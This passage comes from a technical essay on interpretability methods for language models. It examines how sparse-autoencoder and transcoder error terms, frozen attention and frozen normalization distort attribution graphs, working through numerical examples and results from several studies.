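- Subtract another token's error, scaled to the same length, from the full activation. This causes a similar disturbance while leaving the token's own error in place. The comparison is imperfect, because another token's error can also add false information.
- Rescale the activation without changing its direction, to find out how much damage comes from length alone.
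- Try zero, average and resampled replacements, since zeros and averages gave different results in the Gemma experiments.
- Alter single positions as well as all positions together, and report the spread across tokens and layers, because Gurnee's averages concealed both harmless and very harmful reconstructions.
- Report KL divergence alongside loss. ScopeSAE's errors would look worthless or worse on loss alone.
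- Repeat the removal with later neurons held within their natural ranges.
- Train a small adapter after the reconstruction and test it on new text, to find out how much of the damage depends on information that the features lack.

The first control uses other errors rather than Lee and Heimersheim's activation-matched vectors, because those vectors can point in very different directions from the errors. Delisle and Tan describe a vision model in which a single direction holds 96% of the activation variance. Its SAE leaves 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the variance outside that direction, so almost all of the error lies outside it. A vector matched to the activations would instead have about 96% of its squared length along that direction.

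Damage that remains with both the neuron limits and the adapter in place would be the most likely to come from lost information. None of these studies applied both to the same error terms, so it isn't clear how much of the usual added loss would remain.

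## How freezing attention and normalization distorts attribution

Attribution avoids the problem of unnatural activations because researchers compute it from an ordinary run of the model. But the calculation holds attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, so an error term that acts mainly by changing them can receive zero attribution even when removing it would reverse the model's answer.

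### What the frozen derivative leaves out

The frozen linear map J in an error node's edge weight, eᵀ J vₜ, is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at one place affects the residual stream at another. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with the usual backward pass, but they apply stop-gradients to the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, which makes the software treat them as constants. Transcoder features replace the MLP outputs as nodes with their own edges, but nothing replaces the attention patterns or the normalization denominators.

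Apart from the fixed rescaling at each normalization step, J is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through one attention head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and by the head's fixed output map.

The missing terms are easiest to see for a single head at position q. Let xₖ be the normalized stream at position k, vₖ the vector the head would copy from there, and aₖ its attention weight, so that the head's output is z = Σ aₖvₖ. The weights are the softmax of the scores sₖ = x_qᵀ W xₖ, where W is a fixed matrix. A small change in the stream changes the output by

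dz = Σ aₖ dvₖ + Σ aₖ dsₖ (vₖ − z)

dsₖ = dx_qᵀ W xₖ + x_qᵀ W dxₖ

Freezing the pattern keeps the first sum in dz and deletes the second, which covers changes in the query (from the position that is attending) and in the keys (from the positions it could attend to). Because of the factor vₖ − z, moving attention between positions changes z only if their value vectors differ. The full derivative includes paths that enter each head through its values, queries or keys, but the frozen J keeps only the paths through the values.

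For normalization, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, write out the full derivative. RMS normalization, the most common kind in recent models, divides a vector x with d coordinates by R = √(‖x‖²/d + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. Ignoring a learned scale on each coordinate, a small change h to x changes the result by

dN = h/R − x (x·h) / (dR³)

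Freezing the denominator keeps h/R and deletes the other term. That term shrinks everything the next layer receives when h lengthens the stream, and enlarges it when h shortens the stream.

### Derivatives and finite changes

Putting these terms back would give the model's true derivative, but not the effect of removing an error, because removal is a large step and a derivative describes only very small ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study this further gap. For a change δ to an activation, they write

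true effect = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where M is a score read from the output, ∇M is its full gradient and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term.

They find that most of the missing part comes from how the later network responds rather than from nonlinearity at the patched component. Across three model families, curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected. An error vector has no activation function of its own, so all the curvature relevant to error terms is downstream.

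Zhang and Wang also propose using the size of ½ δᵀHδ relative to the first-order estimate as a warning sign. If this ratio is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. The ratio is useful only if the derivatives are taken through the real model. In the local replacement model, the only nonlinearities are the features' activation functions, which are linear except at their thresholds, so the measured curvature would be zero almost everywhere.

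Attribution and ablation sometimes disagree for the simpler reason that they use different replacement values. An edge weight measures an error against zero, so it doesn't estimate the effect of replacing the error with its average. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. When first-order attribution used the connections' averages as its baseline, it had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the effects of replacing connections with those averages. When it used zero as its baseline, the correlation was 0.126.

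### Three errors with no attributed contribution

Suppose an attention head at the last position divides its attention between two earlier tokens. The first adds 4 to a logit if it gets all the attention, and the second subtracts 4 if it does. The first token's attention score is 4 higher than the second's, because the error term at the last position adds 6 to this gap and the features subtract 2. The head therefore gives the first token 98.2% of its attention, and the logit is 3.86. Without the error term, the gap is −2, so the first token gets 11.9% of the attention and the logit is −3.05.

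If the error doesn't feed directly into the logit, its attributed contribution is exactly zero. The graph would show only the two tokens' contents reaching the logit. If features accounted for those contents, the graph's error attribution mass would be zero and its replacement score would be 1, even though the error determined the answer.

Unfreezing the attention pattern recovers little of this effect. The full derivative predicts that removing the error lowers the logit by 0.85, about an eighth of the true 6.9, because the softmax is nearly flat when one token already has almost all the attention. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α). Here α is 0.018, so log(1/α) is about 4, and the 6 units lost when the error is removed are more than enough.

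Normalization can hide an error's effect in a simpler way. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, with a feature contributing f = 1 to the first and an error contributing e = 3 to the second. The output is the first coordinate after RMS normalization. The denominator is √((1 + 9)/2) = 2.24, so the output is 0.45. The error adds nothing to the first coordinate, so its attributed contribution is zero when the denominator is frozen. But removing the error lowers the denominator to 0.71 and raises the output to 1.41, an increase of 0.97. A linear estimate from the full derivative, which includes the denominator's dependence on the error, predicts an increase of 0.40.

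The error in this example is unusually large. If an error makes up 10% of the stream's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, removing it enlarges everything else by about 5% after normalization. The change from one error is small, but it affects every direction the next layer reads and can recur at each layer.

In the third example, an error suppresses a feature. The feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +3 from other features and −2.5 from an error. Its pre-activation is 0.5, so it is inactive and does not appear in the graph, which has nodes only for active features. Removing the error raises the pre-activation to 3, and the feature activates at 3. If its weight to the output is 2, the output increases by 6, which no edge in the graph accounts for.

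The cause here is the feature's threshold, not the frozen attention or normalization. Restoring every deleted term would still give a derivative of zero, since an inactive feature doesn't respond to small changes. Whether the original MLP responds the same way depends on how well the transcoder imitates it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressed features can be important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. The researchers found this by pairing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and examining the features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

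Such switches can be very common, depending on how the dictionary selects its features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed one feature at a time in SAEs for small Pythia models and recorded the effect on the next layer's SAE. These SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features. On five public pairs of SAEs, 74 to 89% of removals changed which features the next SAE kept. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths. In SAEs that keep every positive score, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because their strengths rise smoothly from zero. The thresholded features of Ameisen and colleagues jump as they switch on, but the number kept isn't fixed, so they probably fall between these two cases.

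### When attribution overstates an error

Freezing can also overstate the error's effect. If the feature and the error in the normalization example each contributed 1 to the first coordinate, and the second coordinate were zero, the output would be 2/1.41 = 1.41, and the frozen calculation would attribute half of it to the error. Removing the error would halve both the vector and its denominator, so the output would stay at 1.41.

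When normalization is frozen, attribution credits any part of an error that points along the whole residual stream with an effect that normalization would mostly cancel. SAE errors contain such a part because reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, and in Gurnee's experiment this shortening alone did almost no damage. Transcoder errors may have less of this problem because they are errors in one layer's output, not in the whole stream.

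Attention can also compensate for a removed error. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that each carry a value of 1, and an error supplies the first token's value and 5 units of its attention score. With attention frozen, the error's attribution is 0.5. But removing the error shifts almost all the attention to the second token, so the head's output falls only from 1 to 0.993. Thresholds limit losses similarly. If an error contributes +5 to an active feature and other features contribute −2, removing the error lowers the activation from 3 to 0, a loss of 3 rather than 5.

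Attribution mass is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the errors' effect. Freezing hides the effects that both errors and features have through attention scores and normalization denominators. Because attribution mass is a share, these distortions would cancel if the hidden proportion were the same for both, but there is no obvious reason why it should be.

### Prompts that depend on attention

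Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which freezing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". In one, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits the interesting part of the computation, which is why the model attended to that word (it also came after "Aunt").

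Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with three choices. The graph attributes the answer "B" to features for text following the letter B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers separately found three "correct answer" features, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, confirmed that attention scores carried the effect. The researchers turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where selected attention heads computed their scores. As they did, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The frozen graph gives this path through the attention scores a weight of zero.

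They had to change about 3 to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that without freezing, later heads compensate by attending to "Sally". A calculation with frozen attention also misses this compensation.

Freezing matters much less for some interventions. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that swapping a model's whole activation for one from another input kept 90% of its effect when attention weights were frozen. But for an intervention trained to change the output along learned directions, the part of the effect outside the expected route went largely through attention weights. The distortion therefore depends on the direction of the vector. An error term is neither a whole activation nor a direction trained to change the answer, so neither result shows how much of a typical error's effect goes through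 attention.

### Testing the frozen denominators

In the broadest test of the local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed it and the original model in the same way. They changed the residual stream at one token, using the effects of earlier features, the directions that features respond to, or random directions. For each model, they subtracted the unperturbed run from the perturbed one, then compared the two differences layer by layer.

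One layer after the intervention, the predicted and true changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the predicted change has the right length but a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one, its normalized squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the mismatch at this layer could be entirely in direction.

Further on, the direction became gradually less accurate, but the length became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization denominators are the cause. This is plausible because real normalization limits the length of what each layer receives, however large the perturbation becomes. With frozen denominators, an overlong perturbation enters the next layer without being shortened, and the excess can compound.

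But the local replacement model also uses transcoder features instead of MLPs and holds the error terms constant, and either difference could cause some of the divergence. Rerunning the comparison with live denominators would show how much freezing them contributes. The researchers also froze attention in both models, so the test doesn't measure attention's share of the discrepancy. Agreement with a fully live model would presumably be lower than 0.8.

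Su and colleagues directly tested the effect of freezing the normalization denominator. They studied language models that alternate ordinary attention with a kind that needs less compute. At the input of every ordinary attention layer, they set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero. These coordinates are abnormally large, so deleting them shrinks the denominator and enlarges the token's other coordinates. To isolate this effect, they repeated the deletion with the denominator fixed at its value before the deletion. The table shows mean accuracy on four retrieval tasks.

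| Model | No deletion | Deletion, live denominator | Deletion, frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.91% | 4.49% | 15.23% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.07% | 28.91% | 22.27% |

Freezing the denominator made the deletion look less harmful in the smaller model and more harmful in the larger one. The contrast was sharper on a task that involves extracting fields from documents, where freezing raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2.34% to 29.69%, close to its normal 30.47%, but lowered the larger model's from 41.41% to 19.53%. The deleted coordinates are far more extreme than a typical error term, and the researchers froze the denominator only where they deleted something. Even so, the distortion went in opposite directions in two models of the same design, which makes a general correction factor unlikely.

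Another approach is to remove normalization from the model and then test attribution again. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for the GPT-2 family. LayerNorm is a variant of RMS normalization that also subtracts the mean. They replaced each LayerNorm's varying denominator with a constant, one at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. On filtered test text, the final models' loss was only about 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model.

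They then measured each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. The true direct effect is the change in that logit when one subtracts the head's output just before the final normalization. The usual estimate keeps the normalization denominator from before the subtraction, as an attribution graph does. In the original GPT-2 small, the two differed by 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% interval of 30 to 66%. In a control model with LayerNorm and similar extra training, they differed by 58%. In the model without LayerNorm, the difference was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear.

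This is the clearest measurement of the effect of freezing a single denominator, and 49% is a lot for one step. However, it covers whole attention heads, whose outputs may be larger or smaller than error terms. It also combines the effect of deleting the derivative term with the gap between a derivative and a finite change.

Removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve attribution patching, which surprised the researchers. Attribution patching already uses a gradient that includes the normalization term, so removing LayerNorm could eliminate only the curvature that normalization added. Most of the remaining inaccuracy presumably comes from attention and the MLPs. Unfreezing the normalization denominators would therefore fix one problem with attribution graphs, but it wouldn't make first-order estimates reliable.

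### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues propose to explain attention scores separately. A score is a product of the streams at two positions, so if each stream is a sum of SAE features, a bias and an error, the score is a sum over pairs:

s = Σ (query part)ᵀ W (key part)

They call the terms QK attributions. Unlike the frozen graph, the list of pairs in the earlier attention example would show that terms containing the error add 6 to the gap between the two scores and terms containing features subtract 2.

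To connect the scores to the graph, the researchers also compute "head loadings", the part of each edge that each head carries. On the multiple-choice prompt, a fairly small set of heads carried the edges from option B. These heads attended to "correct answer" features partly because of a constant query-side bias, and they did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving the "correct answer" features from one option to another changed the model's choice.

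The method explains attention scores but not the competition between positions that turns those scores into attention weights. The researchers have no automatic way to find the important reasons the model doesn't attend elsewhere, and they still treat normalization as linear. On the multiple-choice prompt, they couldn't work out in detail how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

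The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues switched to residual-stream SAEs at every layer. Steps through the MLPs therefore became gradients valid only near the current input, instead of exact linear contributions. The alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors, and error nodes dominated the attributions.

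Contributions to attention scores can't simply be added to attribution mass, because they are measured in attention scores rather than logits. There is also no natural way to divide the credit when an error on one side is paired with a feature on the other. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) adopt the convention of splitting a head's credit equally among the paths through its queries, keys and values. They keep the original attention pattern fixed but still trace the parts of the residual stream that produced it.

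This recovers routes that a values-only graph would miss. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, one group of heads acts by changing the queries of the Name Mover heads. Across 100 prompts, the median rank of this group was first among the attention heads credited through those queries. But the amount of credit was a poor guide to causal effect. Components in the model's first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. The method is therefore better for finding where an error might act than for estimating how large its effect is.

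### Recomputing the softmax or following the path

Other repairs try to estimate the size of the effect. The attention example shows what they add:

| Estimate | Change in the logit when the error is removed |
|---|---|
| Frozen derivative | 0 |
| Full derivative | −0.8 |
| Full derivative plus the second-order term | −3.3 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −6.9 |
| Recomputed softmax, everything else linear | −6.9 |
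| Running the model | −6.9 |

Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly for a changed query or key, then use an ordinary gradient to estimate the downstream effect of the new attention weights. This solves the saturation problem, and the full correction takes less compute than two forward passes. The method is exact in the table only because the example has no other nonlinearity. It would still approximate a later threshold, normalization step or second attention layer to first order.

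Correcting one attention score at a time also misses redundancy. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Ablating either of the first two scores moves attention to the other token, which has the same value, so the output doesn't change. The derivative with respect to each score is also zero, because both tokens' values equal the head's output z, making vₖ − z zero. Only ablating both scores together changes the output.

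Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the error's old and new values. The gradients must come from the live model, because with stop-gradients every point in the attention example would give zero. The method handles curvature well but misses jumps. In the suppression example, the feature's gradient is 0 as its pre-activation rises from 0.5 to the threshold at 1, then 1 as the pre-activation rises to 3. Integrating gives a change of 2, but the true change is 3 because the activation jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

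This requires so many gradients that Zhang and Wang estimate it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Their alternative adds the second-order term and, for large changes, splits the step into several smaller ones. With five steps, it gives −7.1 in the attention example. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

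They correct each component separately, which leaves out the interactions between components, so the corrected single effects still wouldn't give the effect of removing all the errors together. Measuring the interactions for n components would take on the order of n² extra calculations. The 520 error nodes in the earlier 20-token example form 134,940 pairs.

Li handles suppressed features by keeping the scores of inactive features, adding the predicted change to each score and then reselecting the active features. For one of the Pythia pairs, this lowered the median error in the predicted change in feature strengths from 74% to 12%. Combining this method with integrated gradients made the predictions almost exact on SAEs that Li trained.

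However, better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the output. On subject-verb agreement, the change in logit difference predicted from the corrected features was off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li attributes this to the test holding the SAE's error at its old value. In the real model, the error changes along with the features and cancels part of their effect.

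Li also found that rerunning the model was faster than using the corrected graph for the number of interventions at a typical position. On an A100 GPU, 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds by rerunning the model and 10.3 milliseconds with the corrected graph. Since there are far fewer error nodes than features, a researcher who needs the size of an error's effect has little reason to approximate it.

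## What is lost when error terms are held fixed

An attribution graph holds the error terms fixed, along with attention and normalization. In the real model, the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction both depend on the layer's input, so the error, which is the difference between them, need not stay the same when the input changes.

### The change in the error

Every activation is a reconstruction plus an error, so a change in the activation also has two parts:

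Δx = Δx̂ + Δe

Here an earlier intervention changes the activation by Δx, the reconstruction by Δx̂ (the decoded change in features) and the error by Δe. Freezing the error treats Δe as zero, so even with perfectly predicted features, the predicted activation is off by exactly Δe.

The size of Δe need not have anything to do with the size of e. Suppose an MLP has one input u and computes y = 2u, and an intervention lowers u from 1 to 0. Two imperfect transcoders fail in opposite ways:

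| | Transcoder A: ŷ = 2u − 3 | Transcoder B: ŷ = u + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error at u = 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Change in y when the error is dropped | −3 | 0 |
| True change in y when u falls to 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Predicted change with the error frozen | −2 | −1 |

Transcoder A has a large error, and removing it does a lot of damage, but freezing it is harmless because the error is the same on every input. Transcoder B has no error on this prompt, so the error's length, its attribution mass and the effect of removing it are all zero. But with its error frozen, transcoder B predicts only half of the true change.

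Freezing the error is less of a problem at the layer where the researcher intervenes. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies models that control robots, multiplies a feature's strength fᵢ by α and adds only the resulting change, (α − 1)·fᵢ·dᵢ, to the original activation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) edits image features in the same way, to keep reconstruction errors from mixing with the feature's effect. Nothing upstream changes in these experiments, so the fixed error is part of the definition of the intervention. At later layers, fixing the error means making an assumption about how the model responds that can be wrong.

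Even at the edited layer, the preserved error may contain part of the concept the researcher is trying to remove. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than to zero, before the output changes much. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. Errors that still carry the concept could be one reason.

### Features that enter and leave

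The best measurements of Δe come from Li's experiments with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. The cutoff is the lowest score among the features kept. A feature that scores just below it has a strength of zero, and the error includes whatever that feature would have contributed to the reconstruction.

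A small change upstream can therefore push one feature over the cutoff and another below it. Zeroing a single feature usually changed which features the next SAE selected, and reducing one by only 10% still did so in 19 to 25% of cases. When a feature entered or left the selection, its strength typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score, because the strength jumped between zero and roughly the cutoff.

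A small example shows what this does to the error. Suppose an SAE keeps one feature (k = 1) and has two to choose from, which point along the two coordinate axes. The activation is (1.00, 0.98), so the SAE keeps the first feature. An earlier intervention then lowers the first coordinate by 0.03, and the features swap:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (1.00, 0) | (0, 0.98) | (−1.00, +0.98) |
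| Error | (0, 0.98) | (0.97, 0) | (+0.97, −0.98) |
| Activation | (1.00, 0.98) | (0.97, 0.98) | (−0.03, 0) |

The activation moved by 0.03 and the reconstruction by 1.40, and the change in the error cancelled nearly all of the reconstruction's change. Adding the old error to the new reconstruction would give (0, 1.96), which counts the second feature's content twice and omits the first feature's.

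Li proves a general version of this. When one feature enters as another leaves, and all feature directions have length 1, the length of their decoded change is at least

cutoff × (distance between the two directions) − 3 × (largest change in any score)

In the example this is 1.00 × 1.41 − 3 × 0.03 = 1.32. The first term doesn't depend on the size of the intervention, so if a very small intervention triggers a swap, the decoded change can be many times larger than the change in the activation.

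In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's own activation change (these are medians over the interventions that changed the selection). Most of it pointed the wrong way: its component along the true change was only 21 to 29% of that change. With the features that stayed selected included, the ratio r of the two lengths was 1.41 to 1.82, and the cosine similarity c between the two changes was 0.27 to 0.50. These medians allow a rough estimate of how far the error moved:

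‖Δe‖ / ‖Δx‖ = √(1 + r² − 2rc) ≈ 1.3 to 1.8

Predicting no change misses the new activation by ‖Δx‖, which gives a ratio of 1. Combining the exact new features with the old error term would therefore typically give a prediction further from the new activation than ignoring the intervention would.

Much of this comes from the TopK rule. In Li's pair of ReLU SAEs, which keep every positive score, the decoded change from features becoming active or inactive was only 0.045 times as long as the activation change.

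Freezing the error wasn't safe in the ReLU SAEs either. Their whole decoded change was 0.64 times as long as the activation change, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, and the same formula puts the change in the error at about 0.8 times the activation change. Along the direction of the activation change, the features accounted for about 38% of it and the error for about 62%, even though the downstream SAE left only 22% of the activation's variance unexplained. This is only one pair of SAEs, and it differs from the TopK pairs in its training as well as its selection rule, but it suggests that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of how they respond to an intervention.

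### What a frozen error does to the output

A large change in the error might not affect the output if it had little effect on later layers. Li's subject-verb agreement test checks this with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets". Li scaled one of the 16 selected features at layer 3 and the last position to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 of its strength. Li recorded how much this changed the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms, then tried to reproduce the change by running the model from layer 4 with various combinations of features and errors. The table covers the 4,893 interventions that changed the logit difference by at least 0.034.

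| Features at layer 4 | Error at layer 4 | Average miss (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.237 |
| Exact new values | Old | 0.269 |
| Exact new values | New | almost zero |
| Predicted, keeping the original selection | Old | 0.146 |

The first row amounts to predicting no change, and the second, which combines exact features with the old error, did slightly worse. The third row must be near zero, because the new features and the new error add up to the new activation. Li ran it on separate prompts to check the code, but it also makes the second row easy to interpret. The features there are exact, so the whole miss of 0.269 comes from holding the error at its old value.

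The fourth row is the ordinary first-order graph, which did best even though it is wrong about which features are active. This is probably because two simplifications partly cancel. The old error already contains content that a newly selected feature would bring, so leaving the feature out avoids counting that content twice. One of Li's controls supports this explanation. Adding the features predicted to enter raised the miss from 0.146 to 0.247, while adding the same number of random features raised it only to 0.185.

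The comparison between 0.269 and 0.237 is fairly fragile. In a preliminary sample of 20 interventions, exact features with the old error missed by 0.136 when the average true change was 0.234, so they did better than predicting no change. The main test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs in a six-layer model. Li had planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence, but dropped it because the model succeeded on only 44% of the trial prompts. Freezing also combines a reconstruction from one run with an error from another, and the resulting unnatural activation may cause some of the miss. I would put little weight on which number is larger, and more on how little the exact features helped when the error was held fixed.

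### Passing a change through two layers

The loss is much clearer when a prediction passes through two layers. Li predicted how interventions at layer 3 change the features at layer 5, using different ways of carrying the change through layer 4. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1.

| What the prediction carries through layer 4 | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Decoded features, predicted with the original selection | 0.884 |
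| Decoded features, exact | 0.996 |
| Activation change, predicted from derivatives | 0.053 |
| Activation change, exact | 0.029 |

Knowing the layer 4 features exactly was about as useful as having no prediction. A first-order estimate that never used those features came within about 5%, because the derivative accounts for the change in the whole activation, including the part the SAE leaves in its error. Li recommends staying in the residual stream and decoding only at the last layer.

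This is awkward for attribution graphs, which are meant to describe intermediate steps in terms of features. Graphs built from residual-stream SAEs at every layer are probably the most exposed, because each step from one layer's features to the next can leave out another change in the error term. Transcoders replace only the MLP's update, so changes elsewhere in the residual stream still reach later layers directly, but the graph represents each MLP's response by its features alone.

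Ameisen and colleagues met a related problem when they intervened over a range of layers. Their usual method, constrained patching, computes the altered MLP outputs once and fixes them throughout the range, which prevents any response within it. The original model then runs normally from the end of the range. Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features layer by layer, so an effect can spread inside the range. They report that repeatedly encoding and decoding the features often leads to cascading errors. Li's 0.996 is a rough indication of how severe these errors can be, although it comes from a different kind of dictionary.

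### Letting the errors respond

The alternative to holding error terms fixed is to recompute each one from its new input. The corrected output then matches the MLP's output on the new input as well as the old one. This makes the replacement model equivalent to the original, so running an experiment with recomputed errors is the same as running it in the original model.

*DifFRACT* tests its image-generator graphs in this way. It argues that only an ablation in the original model can show whether a graph describes that model, since the graph describes the local replacement model and ablations there agree with it by definition. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 most influential features, subtracted each one's contribution from the MLP output at a single position, and measured how the pre-activations of the other 29 changed. The edited layer keeps its error, while the later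 layers respond freely to the edit.

The average rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.68 in graphs that explain image features and 0.55 in those that explain text features. For two other image generators it was 0.62 and 0.58. The 86 graphs came from the paper's case studies, so they aren't a random sample, but the researchers didn't choose the pairs of features by hand.

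The text graphs did worse even though error nodes supplied only 3.5% of the target feature's pre-activation, compared with about 30% in the image graphs. These shares are signed, so opposing errors can cancel, and they include features that the search didn't have the budget to trace. *DifFRACT* attributes the lower rank correlation to scatter among the weaker pairs, and the linear correlations were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.74. Still, the graphs with less error attribution were no better at predicting ablations. Transcoder B shows how this can happen, since it has zero error on the prompt but gets every change wrong.

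These experiments can't measure how much of the discrepancy comes from the errors, because attention and normalization also respond in the original model. The broader perturbation test by Ameisen and colleagues, described earlier, can't either.

A cleaner experiment would run the same intervention twice, recomputing attention and normalization both times. The first run would use the ordinary model. In the second, each later MLP would output its transcoder's prediction for the current input plus the error recorded before the intervention. The difference between the two outputs is the part of the intervention's effect that depends on changes in the errors. Li's patching test does this at a single layer with an SAE.

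Dictionaries may be less reliable in the second run. *ReSAE* (2026) points out that when SAE reconstructions replace the activations at several layers in one pass, the later SAEs receive inputs that drift from their training data. To correct for this, it subtracts what the previous reconstruction predicts before applying the next SAE. For a small intervention, frozen errors would cause less drift than dropped ones, since they restore the original activations exactly when nothing changes. The drift would grow with the size of the intervention.

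Removing an error shows how much the output depends on its present value, and attribution traces that value forward, but neither measures this quantity because neither shows how the value would change. Freezing the errors shows whether the features are enough to predict the model's response to a particular intervention. If freezing makes no difference, the features can account for that response without any change in the errors, though the errors may still be large and necessary, as transcoder A's is. The result holds only for the interventions tested, because a different one could change errors that those left unchanged.

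## Which measure could support a claim of absence

An absence claim covers every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. To be testable, it has to name the inputs, the kind of computation and the size of effect that it rules out:

*On every input x in D, no computation of kind H that passes through the error terms changes the output by more than ε.*

For Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets, D could be the poems in which no features for a planned word appeared, H the choice of a rhyme word before the second line begins, and ε a change of 0.1 in the probability of any set of next tokens. If h is the part of the error terms that carries H, the claim becomes

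distance between M(x) and M(x | do(e = e − h)) ≤ ε, for every x in D

Nobody can run this test directly, because nobody knows h. A researcher who could pick h out of the error would add it to the dictionary as a feature. The alternative is to show the stronger claim that removing any part of the errors changes the output by at most ε. Each measure supports that claim only with an extra premise.

### Error size

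Suppose m is a score read from the output, such as a logit difference. Moving in a straight line from the reconstruction x̂ to the true activation x̂ + e changes m by

m(x̂ + e) − m(x̂) = ∫₀¹ ∇m(x̂ + t·e) · e dt

so the change is at most K‖e‖, where K is the greatest length of the gradient anywhere on the line. With K = 0.02 and an error of length 5, removing the error can't move the score by more than 0.1. The bound allows for attention and normalization, and it also covers partial removals if K holds at every point they can reach.

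K is hard to find because it has to hold along the whole path, and a backward pass gives the gradient only at the true activation. In the earlier attention example, using the gradient at the starting point gives a limit of 0.85, but the true change is 6.9 because the slope is far steeper partway along. Measuring the gradient at more points would have revealed the steeper slope, but no number of measurements can rule out an even steeper point between them.

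One can instead prove a limit on how much each layer can amplify a change and multiply the limits together, but the product is usually too large to be useful. If each of 25 later layers could amplify a change by at most 1.5 times, the product would be about 25,000. Attention has no fixed limit, because an attention score is a product of two activations, and its sensitivity to one grows with the size of the other.

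A K measured at one layer also doesn't carry over to another. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activation at one layer of Llama-3-8B with its SAE reconstruction and compared the outputs. The KL divergence was 8.4 nats at layer 4 and 0.8 at layer 30 (converted from bits). They also found that discrepancies introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while those introduced at layer 24 or later hardly grew. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer mattered much less. They kept only the strongest features at each position, which may not match how the SAEs were trained, so some of the damage at early layers may come from that choice.

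The bound also requires the length of the error on every input in D, and FVU gives only an average. At most 1% of tokens can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the average doesn't limit how large the error is on those tokens.

### Attribution mass

Attribution mass does not bound the errors' effect on the output, because an error that acts through attention can have zero mass and still reverse the model's answer. To get a bound, a researcher would have to assume that the errors in D affect the output only through the frozen linear paths. Checking that assumption means changing the errors and rerunning the model, which makes the attribution unnecessary.

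Even with that assumption, attribution mass can't be compared directly with ε, because it is a share and ε is an amount. If every error fed directly into the output, a mass of μ would limit the change in the output to μT, where T is the sum of the absolute contributions to the output. With μ = 2% and opposing contributions whose absolute values sum to 100 logits, the limit is 2 logits, enough to multiply a token's odds by about 7.

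Even this limit does not hold for longer paths. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from other features and +1 from an error, so its activation is 2. If this feature is the output's only input, with a weight of 1, then the error's mass is 1/20 and T is 2, so the limit is 0.1. Removing the error lowers the output by 1, ten times the limit.

### Removing every error at once

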